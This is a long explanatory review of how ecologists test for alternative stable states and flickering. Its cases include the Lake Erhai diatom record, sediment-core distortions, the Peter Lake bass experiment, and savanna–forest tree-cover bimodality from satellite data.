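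Counting inflection points means that a shoulder in the landscape counts as a state. Livina and colleagues chose this method because it picks up changes faster. In theory, the gain is large for a mixture of two normal curves of equal spread. Its density p is proportional to exp(−x²/2) × cosh(ax + c), where x is measured in SDs from the midpoint, a is half the distance between the means and c depends only on the split. The second derivative of −ln p is therefore 1 − a²/cosh²(ax + c), which becomes negative somewhere whenever a is greater than 1. So a shoulder appears once the means are more than two SDs apart, whatever the split, whereas a second peak at a 5% share requires 3.6 SDs. But skewness or a trend can also produce a shoulder, and a short record contains few of the rare values needed to tell whether it reflects a second state.

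Livina and colleagues tested the method on artificial records with one to four valleys and found that windows of about 400 points were generally enough. Those 400 points covered about seven mean dwell times. Measuring the same stretch ten times as often would give 4,000 points but the same few visits to the valleys.

The method also assumes that the noise has no memory and does not depend on the state, that the system does not oscillate, and that the landscape stays the same within each window. Livina and colleagues attributed a rise in the count of states to four, in one stretch of their climate record, to a trend. A flickering lake violates at least two of these assumptions, because the driver keeps changing and the noise grows with phosphorus.

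The simulated lakes of the previous section show how much this matters, since their true states are known:

- Under weak noise, potential analysis identified both states clearly and matched the true equilibria and the onset of the shift closely.
- Under strong noise and rising input, it located the clear state accurately and mapped the murky one once the lake began visiting it.
- Under growing noise at a fixed input of 0.525, it again located the clear state and found evidence of a murky one, but it also produced many false valleys, which did not persist along the record.

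The method could map the murky state only when the lake was well inside the bistable range. In repeats of the growing-noise runs at inputs of 0.25 and 0.3887, it found no clear second valley. That is correct at 0.25, where the lake has only a clear state. At 0.3887 the murky state is only just coming into existence, so its valley is still small. The ecologists who ran the simulations also acknowledged that knowing the two true states in advance had helped them recognise the valleys, and someone studying a real lake would not have that knowledge.

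Dakos and colleagues had less success with their simulated pasture. It dropped to low biomass more often after about step 2,000 of 10,000, but potential analysis mostly detected one state until about step 8,000. After that it detected several at once, which they took to mean that the data were close to having no clear potential. The method also detected two states in some long windows of a weak-noise record that they had cut off before its collapse.

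### Using the order of the measurements

Threshold autoregressive models use the order of the values in a record, which a histogram discards. An ordinary autoregressive model predicts each value from the few values before it. The threshold version has two sets of coefficients and switches between them when the state crosses a threshold. Fitting the model estimates both the coefficients and the threshold.

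Dakos and colleagues fitted such a model to 500 points of the pasture record, from step 7,200 to step 7,700, when the pasture was switching often and the grazing rate was almost constant. A threshold model that used three previous values fitted significantly better than an ordinary model that used the same number. On the logarithmic, standardised scale of the data, the two fitted processes had means of −0.94 and 0.80, and the threshold was at 0.1.

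The positions of the two means are better evidence of two states than the improved fit. A lake with a single state that recovers faster from high values than from low ones would also need two sets of coefficients, but both processes would pull it towards the same level. In the pasture, each process pulls the biomass towards a mean on its own side of the threshold. The method still assumes that there are only two regimes and that each is linear. The neural network of Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues also uses the order of the observations and does not need equations for each regime, but a detection means only that a record resembles the simulations the network was trained on.

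Phase-space embedding addresses a different problem, which is that a record follows only one of a system's many variables. A cabin on a steadily turning Ferris wheel spends most of its time near the top and bottom, so a histogram of its height has two peaks, even though the cabin never stops. Plotting each height against the height a quarter of a turn earlier recovers the circle, showing one continuous cycle rather than two states.

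Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, looked for two states in a Greenland ice core record covering a period of abrupt warmings. They put the measurements on a regular four-year grid, removed the trend, and plotted each value with the values 20, 40 and 60 years earlier as a point in four dimensions. They chose the 20-year delay using a measure of how much information one value gives about a later one, and the number of dimensions by checking for false neighbours, points that seem close together only because a dimension is missing. Then they compared the points' distances and directions from the centre with those of a four-dimensional normal distribution, using 50,000 resampled datasets to estimate the error. Two peaks remained in the older part of the record, most clearly in the directions, even when the time step, delay or number of dimensions was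 changed.

Rejecting the normal distribution is not enough to show two states, because the big wheel would fail that comparison too. The evidence for two states is that the cloud has two clumps instead of a ring. The reconstruction is only approximate, because the theorem behind embedding applies to systems without random disturbance, which flickering depends on.

### Why two peaks do not prove two stable states

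Bimodality is a property of the data, and bistability is a property of the system. Several things can produce the first without the second.

A record may have two peaks because its driver does. Reschenhofer gives the example of pooled July and September temperatures, which form two peaks because the months differ, although they are not alternative states of the weather. Likewise, if half the lakes in a survey lie among farms and half in forest, their phosphorus levels will have two peaks even if every lake has a single state.

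A steep response to an evenly spread driver can also produce two clusters of values in a record. Suppose lakes follow the lake equation with s = 1 and r = 0.45, slightly below the 0.49 needed for two stable states, and are spread evenly over a wide range of inputs without noise. Each lake settles where a = P − rP⁸/(P⁸ + 1), so the number of lakes per unit of P is proportional to da/dP, which is close to 1 at low and high P but falls to 0.09 at P = 0.97. Lakes near the middle are therefore less than a tenth as common as clear or murky ones, even though each input allows only one state.

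Noise that depends on the state can also create peaks. Consider the model

dx = −x dt + σ√(1 − x²) dW

In one model, the only stable state is x = 0, where the noise is strongest, and the noise falls to zero at x = −1 and x = 1. The long-run distribution is proportional to (1 − x²) raised to the power 1/σ² − 1. If σ is less than 1, this has one peak, at 0. If σ is greater than 1, the power is negative and the values pile up near −1 and 1, because the system stays longer where the noise is weak. Potential analysis would then put a ridge at the stable state.

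To tell the two cases apart, an analyst can estimate the average change at each value of x separately from the size of the random changes. In this model the average change is zero only at x = 0, but with two real valleys it is zero at the bottom of each and at the ridge between them. Dakos and colleagues describe a method that makes these separate estimates and adds a third term for sudden jumps, but it needs very frequent measurements. For the flickering pasture, the method's variance estimates were noisy when plotted against time and informative only when plotted against biomass.

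The instrument or proxy may be non-linear. Suppose the true quantity is normally distributed and the instrument responds along an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. If the curve is steep enough, most readings fall near the lowest or highest possible value, and the record seems to switch between two states. The same worry applies to the Greenland conductivity record that gave flickering its name, because conductivity is only a proxy for dust.

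The dip test and the AIC comparison treat measurements as independent, but measurements of a slowly recovering system are autocorrelated, which makes weak evidence look strong. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95, a thousand measurements estimate the average about as precisely as 26 independent ones. A slow system with only one stable state may spend a long time slightly above its equilibrium and another long time slightly below it, and the two clusters can appear statistically significant in a test that treats all thousand measurements as independent. Measuring more often makes this worse because it adds data points but little new information.

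A fairer test is to simulate many records from a one-state model with the same autocorrelation and count how often they show two peaks as distinct as those in the real record. Dakos and colleagues used 1,000 simulated series this way to check trends in other indicators, and they recommend a similar null model for potential analysis.

### Why one peak does not rule out two states

The system may have stayed in one state throughout the record. If it did switch, it may have visited the other state too rarely to produce a second peak. A state that accounts for 5% of the record produces its own peak only if the two states' means are more than 3.6 SDs apart.

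Measurement error can merge peaks that are well apart. If two states are 4 SDs apart and the error is twice as large as the fluctuations within each state, the combined SD is √5, or about 2.24, times the original. The states are then only 1.8 of the new SDs apart, and the second peak disappears. Averaging also merges the peaks if each measurement covers more time than the system usually spends in one state, as a slice of lake sediment easily can.

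Averaging over time can also help, if lakes keep their states for years. Simulations by Davidson and colleagues showed that a single summer of data from many lakes can neither establish nor exclude two states, because that year's weather obscures the pattern. Averaging several summers removes much of this effect. If the lakes have one state, the averaged points fall closer to a single line relating nutrients to algae. If they have two persistent states, the points form two groups, and a single line fits no better than before.

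Data from 902 Danish and American lakes fell closer to a single trend when averaged over more years. For the 99 lakes with five years of data, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algae in single years and 83% in five-year means, and no second peak emerged. This is a strong argument against long-lasting alternative states as a general explanation of algae in these lakes. It is much weaker evidence against flickering, because when Davidson and colleagues simulated lakes that only occasionally slipped into an unstable second state, the results looked most like those of lakes with no second state.

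### What else counts as evidence

Peaks alone cannot show that a system has two states, so the evidence has to come from how it behaves when conditions change or someone disturbs it. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list bimodality, abrupt shifts and hysteresis as signs of a fold. Davidson and colleagues cite a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh waters, very few of which met established criteria for a true regime shift.

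The most direct evidence of two states is seeing both at the same driver value, either in neighbouring systems or in one system at different times. However, it is hard to know whether the driver is the same. Some of the Danish and American lakes had much less algae than their phosphorus would suggest. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of nitrogen, a second driver that does not appear in a plot of phosphorus alone.

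The evidence for two states is stronger when the new state persists after a temporary push ends, as in the lakes that stayed clear after managers removed fish. The new state has to last much longer than the system takes to recover from small disturbances. If fish need five years to grow back, five years of clear water show only that their recovery is slow. It also helps if researchers can identify a process that maintains each state, such as the feedbacks in Scheffer's account of shallow lakes.

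Hysteresis requires a similar check on timing. A slow-responding system with one stable state lags behind a changing driver, so it follows one path as the driver rises and another as it falls. The gap between the two paths closes if the driver changes more slowly. With two stable states, a gap remains however slowly the driver changes, as long as noise does not carry the system over the ridge between them early.

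An experiment can test for two stable states more directly. Researchers can give several tanks the same nutrient supply and start some with clear water and plants and others with murky water. The tanks will stay different if there are two stable states and converge if there is only one. Researchers can then add increasingly large doses of algae or phosphorus to the clear tanks. If there are two states, the tanks will recover from every dose up to a certain size and settle in the murky state after a larger one. That threshold also shows where the ridge between the states lies.

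## Did lakes flicker before they shifted?

Few monitoring records cover the decades before a lake's lasting change, so ecologists look for flickering in lake-bed mud. The mud contains layers of glassy shells left by dead diatoms, which are single-celled algae. Different diatom species do well at different nutrient levels, so their shells provide a proxy record of the lake's condition. Ecologists collect this record by drawing up a core, a column of mud in a tube, with the oldest material at the bottom.

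The best-known claim that a real lake flickered is about Lake Erhai in south-western China. In *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition*, Wang, Dearing and colleagues (2012) compared the lake's diatom record with simulations from a phosphorus model of the kind described earlier.

### The Erhai record

Around 2001 the mix of diatom species in Erhai changed abruptly as the lake became eutrophic. Wang and colleagues found that, starting 10 to 30 years before the shift, the variance of the diatom record rose while its lag-1 autocorrelation and skewness fell.

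Wang and colleagues concluded that Erhai had flickered, mainly because autocorrelation fell while variance rose. Critical slowing down raises both, so it would not explain this record. The falling skewness also fits flickering, since skewness declined in the simulated flickering lakes while variance was still rising.

They also compared the distribution of values in two periods. The values from 1971–2000 had two peaks, unlike those from 1941–70, as one would expect if a second stable state had become possible. But they acknowledged that their data were too sparse for a full potential analysis. Even yearly values would give only 30 per period, and potential analysis generally needs about 400. A single lasting shift from one mix of diatom species to another partway through the period would also produce much the same histogram, without any flickering.

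Falling autocorrelation is a surprising sign of flickering, because flickering makes autocorrelation jump in simulated lakes with complete records. Wang and colleagues attributed the difference to sparse sediment data. In their simulation, autocorrelation rose before the shift when they used the whole series and fell when they kept only every twentieth point.

As a rough example, suppose that a lake stays in each state for five years on average. The switching alone gives a correlation of 0.67 between one year and the next, but practically zero between measurements 20 years apart, because the lake has switched about four times in the meantime. Before the flickering starts, a sparse record can still have a high autocorrelation, since a slow drift in nutrients makes neighbouring values alike. Flickering then adds variation that looks random at this spacing, and the autocorrelation drops.

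### The objection about data processing

Six months later, Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013) proposed in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift* that the Erhai results reflected the data processing more than the diatoms. They accepted that flickering might appear in some sediment records but doubted that it had appeared in Erhai's.

Their objection is that the usual indicators need values at regular time intervals, which a core does not provide. Newer mud compresses older mud, and lakes often collected less sediment before they became eutrophic, so a slice of the same thickness covers more years further down. Analysts commonly interpolate, drawing straight lines between the samples and reading off a value for each year.

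Interpolation alone can produce trends. Suppose a lake never flickers, slows down or drifts, and its yearly values are independent with a variance of 1. If it is sampled every g years and the samples are interpolated back to yearly values, the resulting series has an average variance of (2g² + 1)/(3g²) and a lag-1 autocorrelation of (2g² − 2)/(2g² + 1). The last column of the table also includes the effect of each slice of mud blending all the years it covers.

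| Years between samples | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance | Variance if each sample also averages those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (deep in the core) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 (near the top) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance rises and the autocorrelation falls towards the present, even though the lake itself has not changed. Erhai showed the same two trends. The effect would be weaker in a real lake, where consecutive years are already similar, but it would be in the same direction as the trends that Wang and colleagues interpreted as flickering.

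Interpolating between samples five years apart reduces skewness to about 93% of its true value, and averaging within slices reduces it further. So if the true skewness is positive and constant, uneven sampling makes it appear to rise towards the present, but at Erhai it fell. The objection explains this trend less well than the other two. However, the skewness trend is also the least trustworthy of the three, because a few extreme values can dominate the skewness of a short record.

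Wang and colleagues published a reply alongside the comment in June 2013. Later researchers cite the comment's objection as a reason to be careful with sediment records, and several of them tested how much sediment cores distort the statistics.

### What a core does to the warning signals

Frossard, Saussereau and colleagues (2015), in *What is the robustness of early warning signals to temporal aggregation?*, tested the effect of averaging alone, without interpolation. They simulated a harvested population that collapses when the harvest grows too large, 200 times with weak noise, so that it slowed down, and 200 times with strong noise, so that it flickered. They then averaged each series using block lengths from two to ten time steps, to imitate progressively thicker slices. To measure the trend before the collapse, they cut each series into ten segments and calculated Kendall's tau, a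 rank correlation that shows how consistently an indicator increases from one segment to the next.

In the flickering series, the standard deviation still rose significantly after averaging over five steps, but the trend was gone at ten, when only three values remained in each segment. The rise in autocorrelation was still present after averaging over two steps in the series that slowed down. In the flickering series, it was barely detectable in the original data and disappeared with any averaging. Skewness showed no significant trend in either series, even before averaging.

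Taranu, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Can we detect ecosystem critical transitions and signals of changing resilience*, went further and built artificial cores. They first simulated a lake for 1,000 years with a phosphorus model while nutrient input slowly rose, and cut out the 300 years before the shift and the 100 years after it. Then they turned the lake's history into mud in three steps:

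- They added random noise to stand for uneven settling and decay, which affect the sediment but not the lake.
- They blended neighbouring yearly layers, as burrowing animals do, using a bell-shaped weighting with a standard deviation of 2.5 or 5.5 layers.
- They compressed the older layers, using rates fitted to real cores, and sliced the result into pieces one centimetre thick.

At the intermediate rate of compression, a centimetre of core covers about 2.2 years at the top and nearly 16 years at a depth corresponding to 400 years ago. The whole history fits in 57 slices, compared with 115 at low compression and 25 at high compression.

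Mixing raised autocorrelation by making each layer partly a copy of its neighbours. Compression weakened the rise in autocorrelation and made each value depend on several earlier ones, not only the one before. The rise in variance survived better. It was still visible before the shift in the simulated lakes that flickered, where the autocorrelation signal had mostly vanished.

Even so, individual runs were unreliable. When Taranu and colleagues repeated the slowing-down simulation 100 times with intermediate mixing and compression, neither variance nor autocorrelation increased consistently before the transition, and autocorrelation often peaked after it. The common practice of measuring the trend up to the peak is therefore risky, because it makes analysts more likely to find a significant trend.

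One of Taranu and colleagues' results supports the Erhai study. To check for false alarms, they made cores from a lake that became richer in nutrients without any abrupt shift. Greater compression at depth could have made variance appear to grow towards the top, as in the last column of the table above, but the variance decreased slightly. Uneven averaging therefore does not always create a rising trend. This does not fully answer Carstensen and colleagues' objection, however, because Taranu and colleagues calculated the indicators slice by slice, without interpolating to regular years. When they weighted the slices by the time gaps between them, they sometimes introduced strong trends. They could remove these trends when there was little noise, but with more noise the effects were inconsistent.

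In a broader test, Asena, Perry and Wilmshurst (2026, *Information loss in palaeoecological data from process and observer error*) simulated 31 archives of communities drawn from 200 possible species under an abruptly changing environment. They then mixed the cores, took samples at wider intervals and counted fewer remains per sample. Wider sample spacing again did the most harm, especially when combined with low counts. The summary statistic that responds to short-term variation was affected more than the one that traces the long-term trend. Their simulations did not include flickering, but the result suggests that cores preserve evidence that a community changed better than evidence of how it fluctuated beforehand.

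### How much of the Erhai case is left

Nobody in the 2013 exchange disputed that the diatoms changed around 2001. The rise in variance is the next most reliable evidence, because simulated cores preserve variance when they lose other signals. But a rise in variance alone is not enough to identify flickering.

The diagnosis of flickering depended on autocorrelation, the indicator that cores distort most. A lake that flickered could leave a record in which variance rises and autocorrelation does not, but a lake that only slowed down could leave the same record if mixing and compression obscured its rising autocorrelation. Interpolation can also add a fall in autocorrelation where there was none. The Erhai pattern is compatible with flickering, but it no longer rules out slowing down, as Wang and colleagues had used it to do.

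The two peaks and the falling autocorrelation are also hard to reconcile. Both depend on how the lake's dwell time compares with the number of years in one slice. The next table shows this for a lake that spends equal time in its two states and is recorded in contiguous slices, with no other source of variation.

| Mean dwell time in each state | Slices formed wholly in one state | Autocorrelation between neighbouring slices |
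|---|---|---|
| 5 times the span of a slice | 82% | 0.77 |
| 2 times | 61% | 0.54 |
| Same as the slice | 37% | 0.33 |
| One-fifth of the slice | 1% | 0.06 |

If the lake stays in each state for much longer than the period a slice covers, most slices record a single state and the two peaks remain distinct, but neighbouring slices are very similar. If it switches quickly, the autocorrelation is low, but nearly every slice blends the two states, so the peaks merge. Wang and colleagues could still be right on both counts if neighbouring slices had been even more alike before the flickering began, for example because the lake was changing slowly and smoothly. The simulation in which they kept every twentieth point avoids this problem because each point is a snapshot, not an average over time like a slice of mud.

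The small number of samples makes all of this harder to judge. With the low compression rate from Taranu and colleagues, a core taken in 2010 and cut into one-centimetre slices would contain about 18 slices for 1971–2000 and 14 for 1941–70. At the intermediate rate, it would contain about 10 and 7. A histogram of so few values can easily have two peaks by chance.

A stronger test would simulate a lake with one stable state, apply mixing, compression, slicing and interpolation to its record, and count how often the indicators change as they did at Erhai. Analysts could also use methods that accept unevenly spaced values without interpolation.

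A later study, *Critical Transitions in Lake Ecosystem State May Be Driven by Coupled Feedback* (Wang, Dearing and Langdon, 2022), uses Erhai to examine how linked feedbacks may drive shifts in a lake's state. Such feedbacks would support the idea that Erhai has two stable states, which flickering requires, but would not show that it moved back and forth between them before 2001. A lake may also have more than one driver. *Long-term empirical evidence, early warning signals, and multiple drivers of regime shifts*, which draws on a diatom core among other data, reports a critical transition with hysteresis in a lake under the combined pressure of warming, nutrients and changes in its food web. The variance of a diatom record may rise because any one of these has become more erratic.

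### Lake Geneva

Some lakes have sediment in visible yearly layers, called varves, which avoids some of these difficulties. Varves form only where little disturbs the bottom, so the sediment is hardly mixed. Taranu and colleagues searched published cores for examples of different kinds of change and chose Lake Geneva as a possible case of flickering.

The Geneva record combines several cores of annually layered sediment and resolves changes over about two years. The measure of the lake's state is the estimated volume of oxygen-poor deep water, a symptom of eutrophication. Oxygen-poor water appeared in the 1950s. The lake went from low to high nutrient levels between the 1960s and the 1980s, then gradually recovered.

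Taranu and colleagues turned to time-varying autoregression, in which the model's coefficients can change along the record, because the usual sliding windows had performed badly on their artificial cores. One coefficient tracks the baseline, and a jump in it marks a shift. The others show how strongly the system returns to the baseline, and the dominant eigenvalue summarises them. When the eigenvalue reaches 1, the system has stopped returning, which is what happens at a fold. In the Geneva record, the baseline shifted and the eigenvalue indicated a loss of stability around 1970.

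This is stronger evidence for an abrupt transition in the lake than for flickering. The eigenvalue measures recovery, and it can approach 1 even if a lake never enters a second state. In Lake Anarry, a shallow Irish lake in the same study, it stayed near 1 for most of the record, although Taranu and colleagues judged that this noisy lake did not behave like a flickering one. When they applied the method to an artificial core from a lake that did flicker, it detected the shift but dated the loss of stability too late.

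For the simulated lakes, they also measured flickering more directly by fitting a threshold between the two states and counting how often the record crossed it. Crossings should be rare at first, bunch together during the flickering and then stop. The count needs many samples, and the Geneva series has only 77 points.

Winter weather could also explain, more simply, an oxygen record that jumps up and down. Lake Geneva is about 310 metres deep, and its bottom water gets fresh oxygen mainly when cold winters mix surface water downwards. Mild and cold winters alternate irregularly, so the volume of oxygen-poor water could swing widely even if the lake had only one stable state. To tell this apart from flickering, one would have to check whether the swings continue after the weather that started them has passed.

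### A lake that researchers pushed

An experiment on a whole lake avoids the problems of sediment records and allows a comparison. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, experimented on Peter Lake, a small lake in northern Michigan. Minnows and other small fish that eat zooplankton dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass to eat them. Minnows compete with young bass, which then grow slowly and seldom reach adulthood. Once there are enough adult bass to thin out the minnows, young bass thrive and bass become dominant. Each community therefore maintains itself, much as clear and murky water do.

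Carpenter and colleagues changed the driver themselves by adding 12 adult bass to a lake in the summer of 2008 and two groups of 15 in 2009. They left a nearby bass-dominated lake alone as a reference. The additions led to a burst of breeding that produced nearly 1,300 young bass by late August 2009. Minnow numbers fell, and by mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar levels of small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll.

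Floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes, and Carpenter and colleagues calculated warning indicators from the daily values of the preceding 28 days. In Peter Lake the variance was high for most of 2009 and the start of 2010, and for long stretches the estimated rate of recovery from disturbances was close to zero. The reference lake, under the same weather, did not show these changes. The signals appeared after the transition had begun but more than a year before the food web finished changing. Carpenter and colleagues noted that swings in skewness were consistent with shifts between alternative states, but did not describe the lake as flickering.

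That description came two years later, when Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013) plotted the experiment's daily catches of small fish in *Flickering as an early warning signal*. They pointed out short excursions to the other state, with few minnows, a year before the final shift. The plot was an illustration in their introduction, and they did not test the data for flickering.

Several of the experimenters gave the same fish data a different interpretation in *Evidence of alternate attractors from a whole-ecosystem regime shift experiment* (Seekell, Cline and colleagues, 2013). They analysed four summers of daily catches from 30 minnow traps around the shore, using a model to remove any linear pattern in the average catch and in its variability. The remaining variation was steady before the first bass were added, swung up and down by a roughly constant amount during the transition, and was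 steady again after the last bass were added. They interpreted this as a stable state giving way to a limit cycle, a loop that a system keeps repeating by itself, and then to a new stable state. A test for leftover non-linear structure was significant at the 5% level in 21 of 24 versions.

On this account the lake did have two states, but the swings between them came from interactions among predators and prey and would have happened without random disturbances. Fairly regular timing would point to a cycle, but the transition lasted only about three summers, with no trapping in winter, so the record is too short to measure any rhythm well. Seekell and colleagues smoothed the data before plotting the swings, which can make random variation look more wave-like than it is, but their significance test used the unsmoothed values, so this does not affect it.

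Both readings take the catches as a measure of how many fish were in the lake, but catches also depend on how the fish behave. Minnows that sense a predator gather in shoals and hide near the shore. Carpenter and colleagues found that the fish were patchily distributed occasionally in 2008 and 2009 and more often in 2010. Catches also fell immediately after the first 12 bass arrived, faster than so few predators could plausibly have eaten the minnows. A brief dip in the catch could therefore mean that the fish had moved. For the population itself to switch to the low state and back, the minnows would have had to die off and breed back within the same short period.

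It is also unclear how firmly the lake had settled in its new state. Seekell and colleagues report that the food web had stabilised towards the end of 2010. But in June 2011 the team added 32 more bass, in case a harsh winter killed enough fish to let minnows dominate the lake again. So nobody observed for long whether the bass-dominated state would last without more stocking.

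## What do two peaks in tree cover show?

A lake can change state within a few summers, but a savanna (grassland with scattered trees) may need decades to grow into forest, where the tree crowns close and shade out the grass. The satellite series that ecologists use most for tree cover starts only in 2000. To test whether savanna and forest are alternative stable states, ecologists have therefore mostly looked at many places once instead of watching one place for a long time, an approach called substituting space for time.

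The substitution treats places with the same rainfall as one place watched over a very long period, so the share of places that are forest stands in for the share of time one place would spend as forest. It treats places with different rainfall as one place whose climate slowly changes. Higgins, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing the alternative ecosystem states proposition in the African savanna-forest domain*, note that the method assumes much of the variation between places comes from the state each one started in. If it comes from soil, terrain or land use instead, the map reveals little about change over time.

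### The gap between savanna and forest

In October 2011, two teams published analyses of the same satellite product, MODIS VCF, in the same issue of *Science*. MODIS VCF estimates the percentage of tree cover in each small square of land. In these studies, tree cover is the state and rainfall is the driver.

Staver, Archibald and Levin (2011), in *The Global Extent and Determinants of Savanna and Forest as Alternative Biome States*, compared tree cover with rainfall, dry-season length, soil texture and fire, leaving out cropland and converted pasture. In Africa and South America, many map squares had less than 50% or more than about 60% tree cover, but few fell in between. Forest appeared only where more than about 1,000 millimetres of rain fell in a year and the dry season lasted less than about seven months. Above 2,500 millimetres there was only forest. Between about 1,000 and 2,500 millimetres,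 savanna and forest were both common where the dry season was short enough for forest.

Australia had no second peak because it had hardly any forest. Most of its rain at these latitudes falls in a monsoon lasting a few months, so even places with enough rain for forest have dry seasons too long for it. Australia's lack of forest therefore fits the climate limits found on the other continents.

Staver and her colleagues explained the gap by fire. Fire spreads through grass and keeps young trees from growing tall. Once trees cover about 45 to 50% of the ground, they break up the grass and fire can no longer spread. Fire would then keep savanna open, and its absence would let forest stay closed. Where the climate allowed both, fire distinguished savanna from forest well, but soil texture did not. The pattern was weaker in South America, where forests burn more often.

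This pattern is consistent with a feedback between trees and fire, but it would also appear without one. If wet ground in a valley favours trees and also stops fires, the valley will have forest and no fire, and the hill above it will have grass and frequent fire, even if each place has only one stable state.

In *Global Resilience of Tropical Forest and Savanna to Critical Transitions* (2011), Hirota and three colleagues found three peaks in tree cover among one-square-kilometre blocks in Africa, Australia and South America: almost no trees, about 20% cover and about 80%. Blocks with roughly 5% or 60% cover were rare. *Tropical tree cover in a heterogeneous environment* (2019) suggests that Staver's team missed the treeless peak because they excluded areas of bare soil.

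The savanna and forest peaks stayed near 20% and 80% tree cover over a wide range of rainfall, and only their heights changed. This is the study's strongest evidence for separate states, because if tree cover followed rainfall smoothly, a single peak would move from 20% through 50% to 80% as the climate got wetter.

### Reading resilience from a map

Hirota and her colleagues measured resilience in two ways. They first used potential analysis to find the valleys at each rainfall level, and took the width of each valley as the resilience of that state. Towards the dry end of the forest's range, the ridge comes closer to the forest valley, so a smaller loss of trees should tip a forest into savanna. Their second, simpler measure of a forest's resilience was the fraction of places with the same rainfall that are forest. On their map of South America, the least resilient forests were in the central-eastern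 and southeastern Amazon basin, where people were already clearing land.

Both measures take common states to be stable ones, which works if places have switched often enough that their starting conditions no longer matter. In the two-valley model from earlier, a system at h = 0 spends half its time in each state in the long run. But if a thousand copies all start in the old state, only about 16% will be in the new state after 50 time units, about a fifth of the mean dwell time. Judging resilience from the copies at that point would make the old state look far more resilient than it is. Many savannas may also have shared a starting state. Staver and her colleagues cite evidence that savannas in areas now wet enough for forest probably formed during drier periods.

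Scheffer, Hirota and colleagues (2012) extended the approach to the far north in *Thresholds for boreal biome transitions*. They found that tree cover did not decline gradually towards the edges of the boreal forest, and that places with about 10% cover were relatively rare. They inferred that forest could shift abruptly to sparse woodland or treeless land, and tundra to denser tree cover.

Newer data complicate this inference. Rotbarth and colleagues, in *Boreal forests are heading for an open state* (2024), sampled two million boreal plots over 2000–2020 and again found two peaks, at 5–15% and about 60% cover. But they also found that dense southern forests were thinning while sparse northern ones were filling in. Magney and Pierrat, in *Shifting equilibria in a warming boreal forest* (2025), report the resulting projection as a more uniform open forest of 30 to 50% cover by 2100. That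 range lies between the two peaks, and if it were unstable, plots should be moving away from it. The projection covers future decades, and the stable states themselves may shift with the climate, but it shows that a map of tree cover and a record of how cover changes can suggest different conclusions about stability.

### Does the satellite product create the gap?

MODIS VCF estimates tree cover from satellite readings. It uses a classification and regression tree, a procedure that sorts squares into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings and then estimates tree cover within each group. Niall Hanan and others argued in 2014 that this procedure makes estimates bunch together, so it can produce several peaks even if real tree cover is spread evenly.

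In reply, Staver and Hansen (2015) examined the product's errors in *Analysis of stable states in global savannas* and concluded that calibration bias did not cause the gap between low and high cover. They conceded, however, that the product resolves cover poorly below about 20 to 30%. This weakens Hirota's claim of a separate treeless state, because that claim depends on telling 0% from 20%. In an answer with the same title, Hanan, Tredennick and colleagues (2015) accepted several of these points but still doubted that a method built on discontinuous steps could test for discontinuities.

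Gerard, Hooftman and colleagues (2017), in *MODIS VCF should not be used to detect discontinuities in tree cover*, found a problem one step earlier, in the examples that the makers used to train the procedure. The makers had taken satellite images with 30-metre squares, put each square into one of four classes, and given every square in a class the same value:

| True tree cover of a 30-metre square | Value used in training |
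|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0% |
| 11–40% | 25% |
| 41–60% | 50% |
| 61–100% | 80% |

They then averaged these values over blocks of 250 or 500 metres. A block with 65% cover throughout therefore entered the training data as 80%, and one with 58% cover as 50%. Blocks that mix several classes can still have intermediate averages, but many intermediate values disappear from landscapes where cover changes gradually. In simulations by Gerard and colleagues, this produced gaps at 8–18%, 33–45% and 55–75% cover. The last range includes the gap between savanna and forest.

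For a region of Zambia, Hansen's group had also made tree-cover maps without rounding the training data, and those maps reproduced the continuous range of cover in independent reference data. The standard product, by contrast, had too few values near 10% and 40% for the same region. This is good evidence against fine divisions within savanna, but it does not directly test the gap around 60%.

Field plots suggest that the savanna peak is also at the wrong tree cover value. Adzhar, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *MODIS Vegetation Continuous Fields tree cover needs calibrating in tropical savannas*, compared the product with 17 forest and 31 savanna plots on three continents and found that it underestimates cover by up to 29% where cover is between about 19% and 81%. *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system* (2024) treats the product as usable for comparing forest with savanna but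 not savanna with grassland, which seems fair. The number of peaks is less certain, since *A Changing Number of Alternative States in the Boreal Biome* (2015) reports that a newer version of the product changed the count in the boreal region.

### Are the places otherwise alike?

Even a perfect map of tree cover would not show whether forest and savanna with the same rainfall are alike in other conditions. Hirota and her colleagues acknowledged that their sites differed in terrain, soil, rainfall variability and human pressure, and that these differences would widen the range of rainfall over which both states seemed possible.

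Higgins and colleagues illustrate how this can make alternative stable states seem to exist when they don't. In their simulated world, forest grows wherever soil moisture is at least 0.4 and savanna grows everywhere else, regardless of history. Soil moisture rises with rainfall and is higher in valleys than on hilltops. Someone who knows only the rainfall will find a broad middle range in which either vegetation can occur, and might mistake it for bistability. Including whether each site is in a valley or on a hilltop makes every prediction correct, but misclassifying even a small percentage of the sites widens the uncertain range again.

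Published maps of Africa show the same sensitivity. The 2011 map by Staver's team put most of the continent's rainforest in the zone where savanna is also possible. In 2020, Aleman and others used surveys of plant species, which don't rely on the satellite product. They got an even larger zone using rainfall alone, but when they used several environmental variables, the zone was smaller than in 2011 and in different places. In 2023, Higgins and others used the same surveys to model which climates suit trees and grasses, and got a considerably smaller zone. So the plant surveys confirm that forest and savanna overlap in rainfall, but the size of the overlap depends heavily on what else the model includes.

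Terrain is a particularly useful test because fire and trees can change the soil or the local climate but hardly change the hills. In *Topography is a Major Determinant of Forest–Savanna Distributions in Mosaic Landscapes*, Zwaan, Staal and colleagues (2026) studied 10,618 landscapes in Central Africa, each about 10 by 10 kilometres and containing at least 5% of both forest and savanna. For each landscape, they trained a model to tell forest from savanna using only slope, the direction the slope faces, and height relative to the ground within 50, 500 and 5,000 metres. They sampled equal numbers of forest and savanna squares, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the models were right 75% of the time on average.

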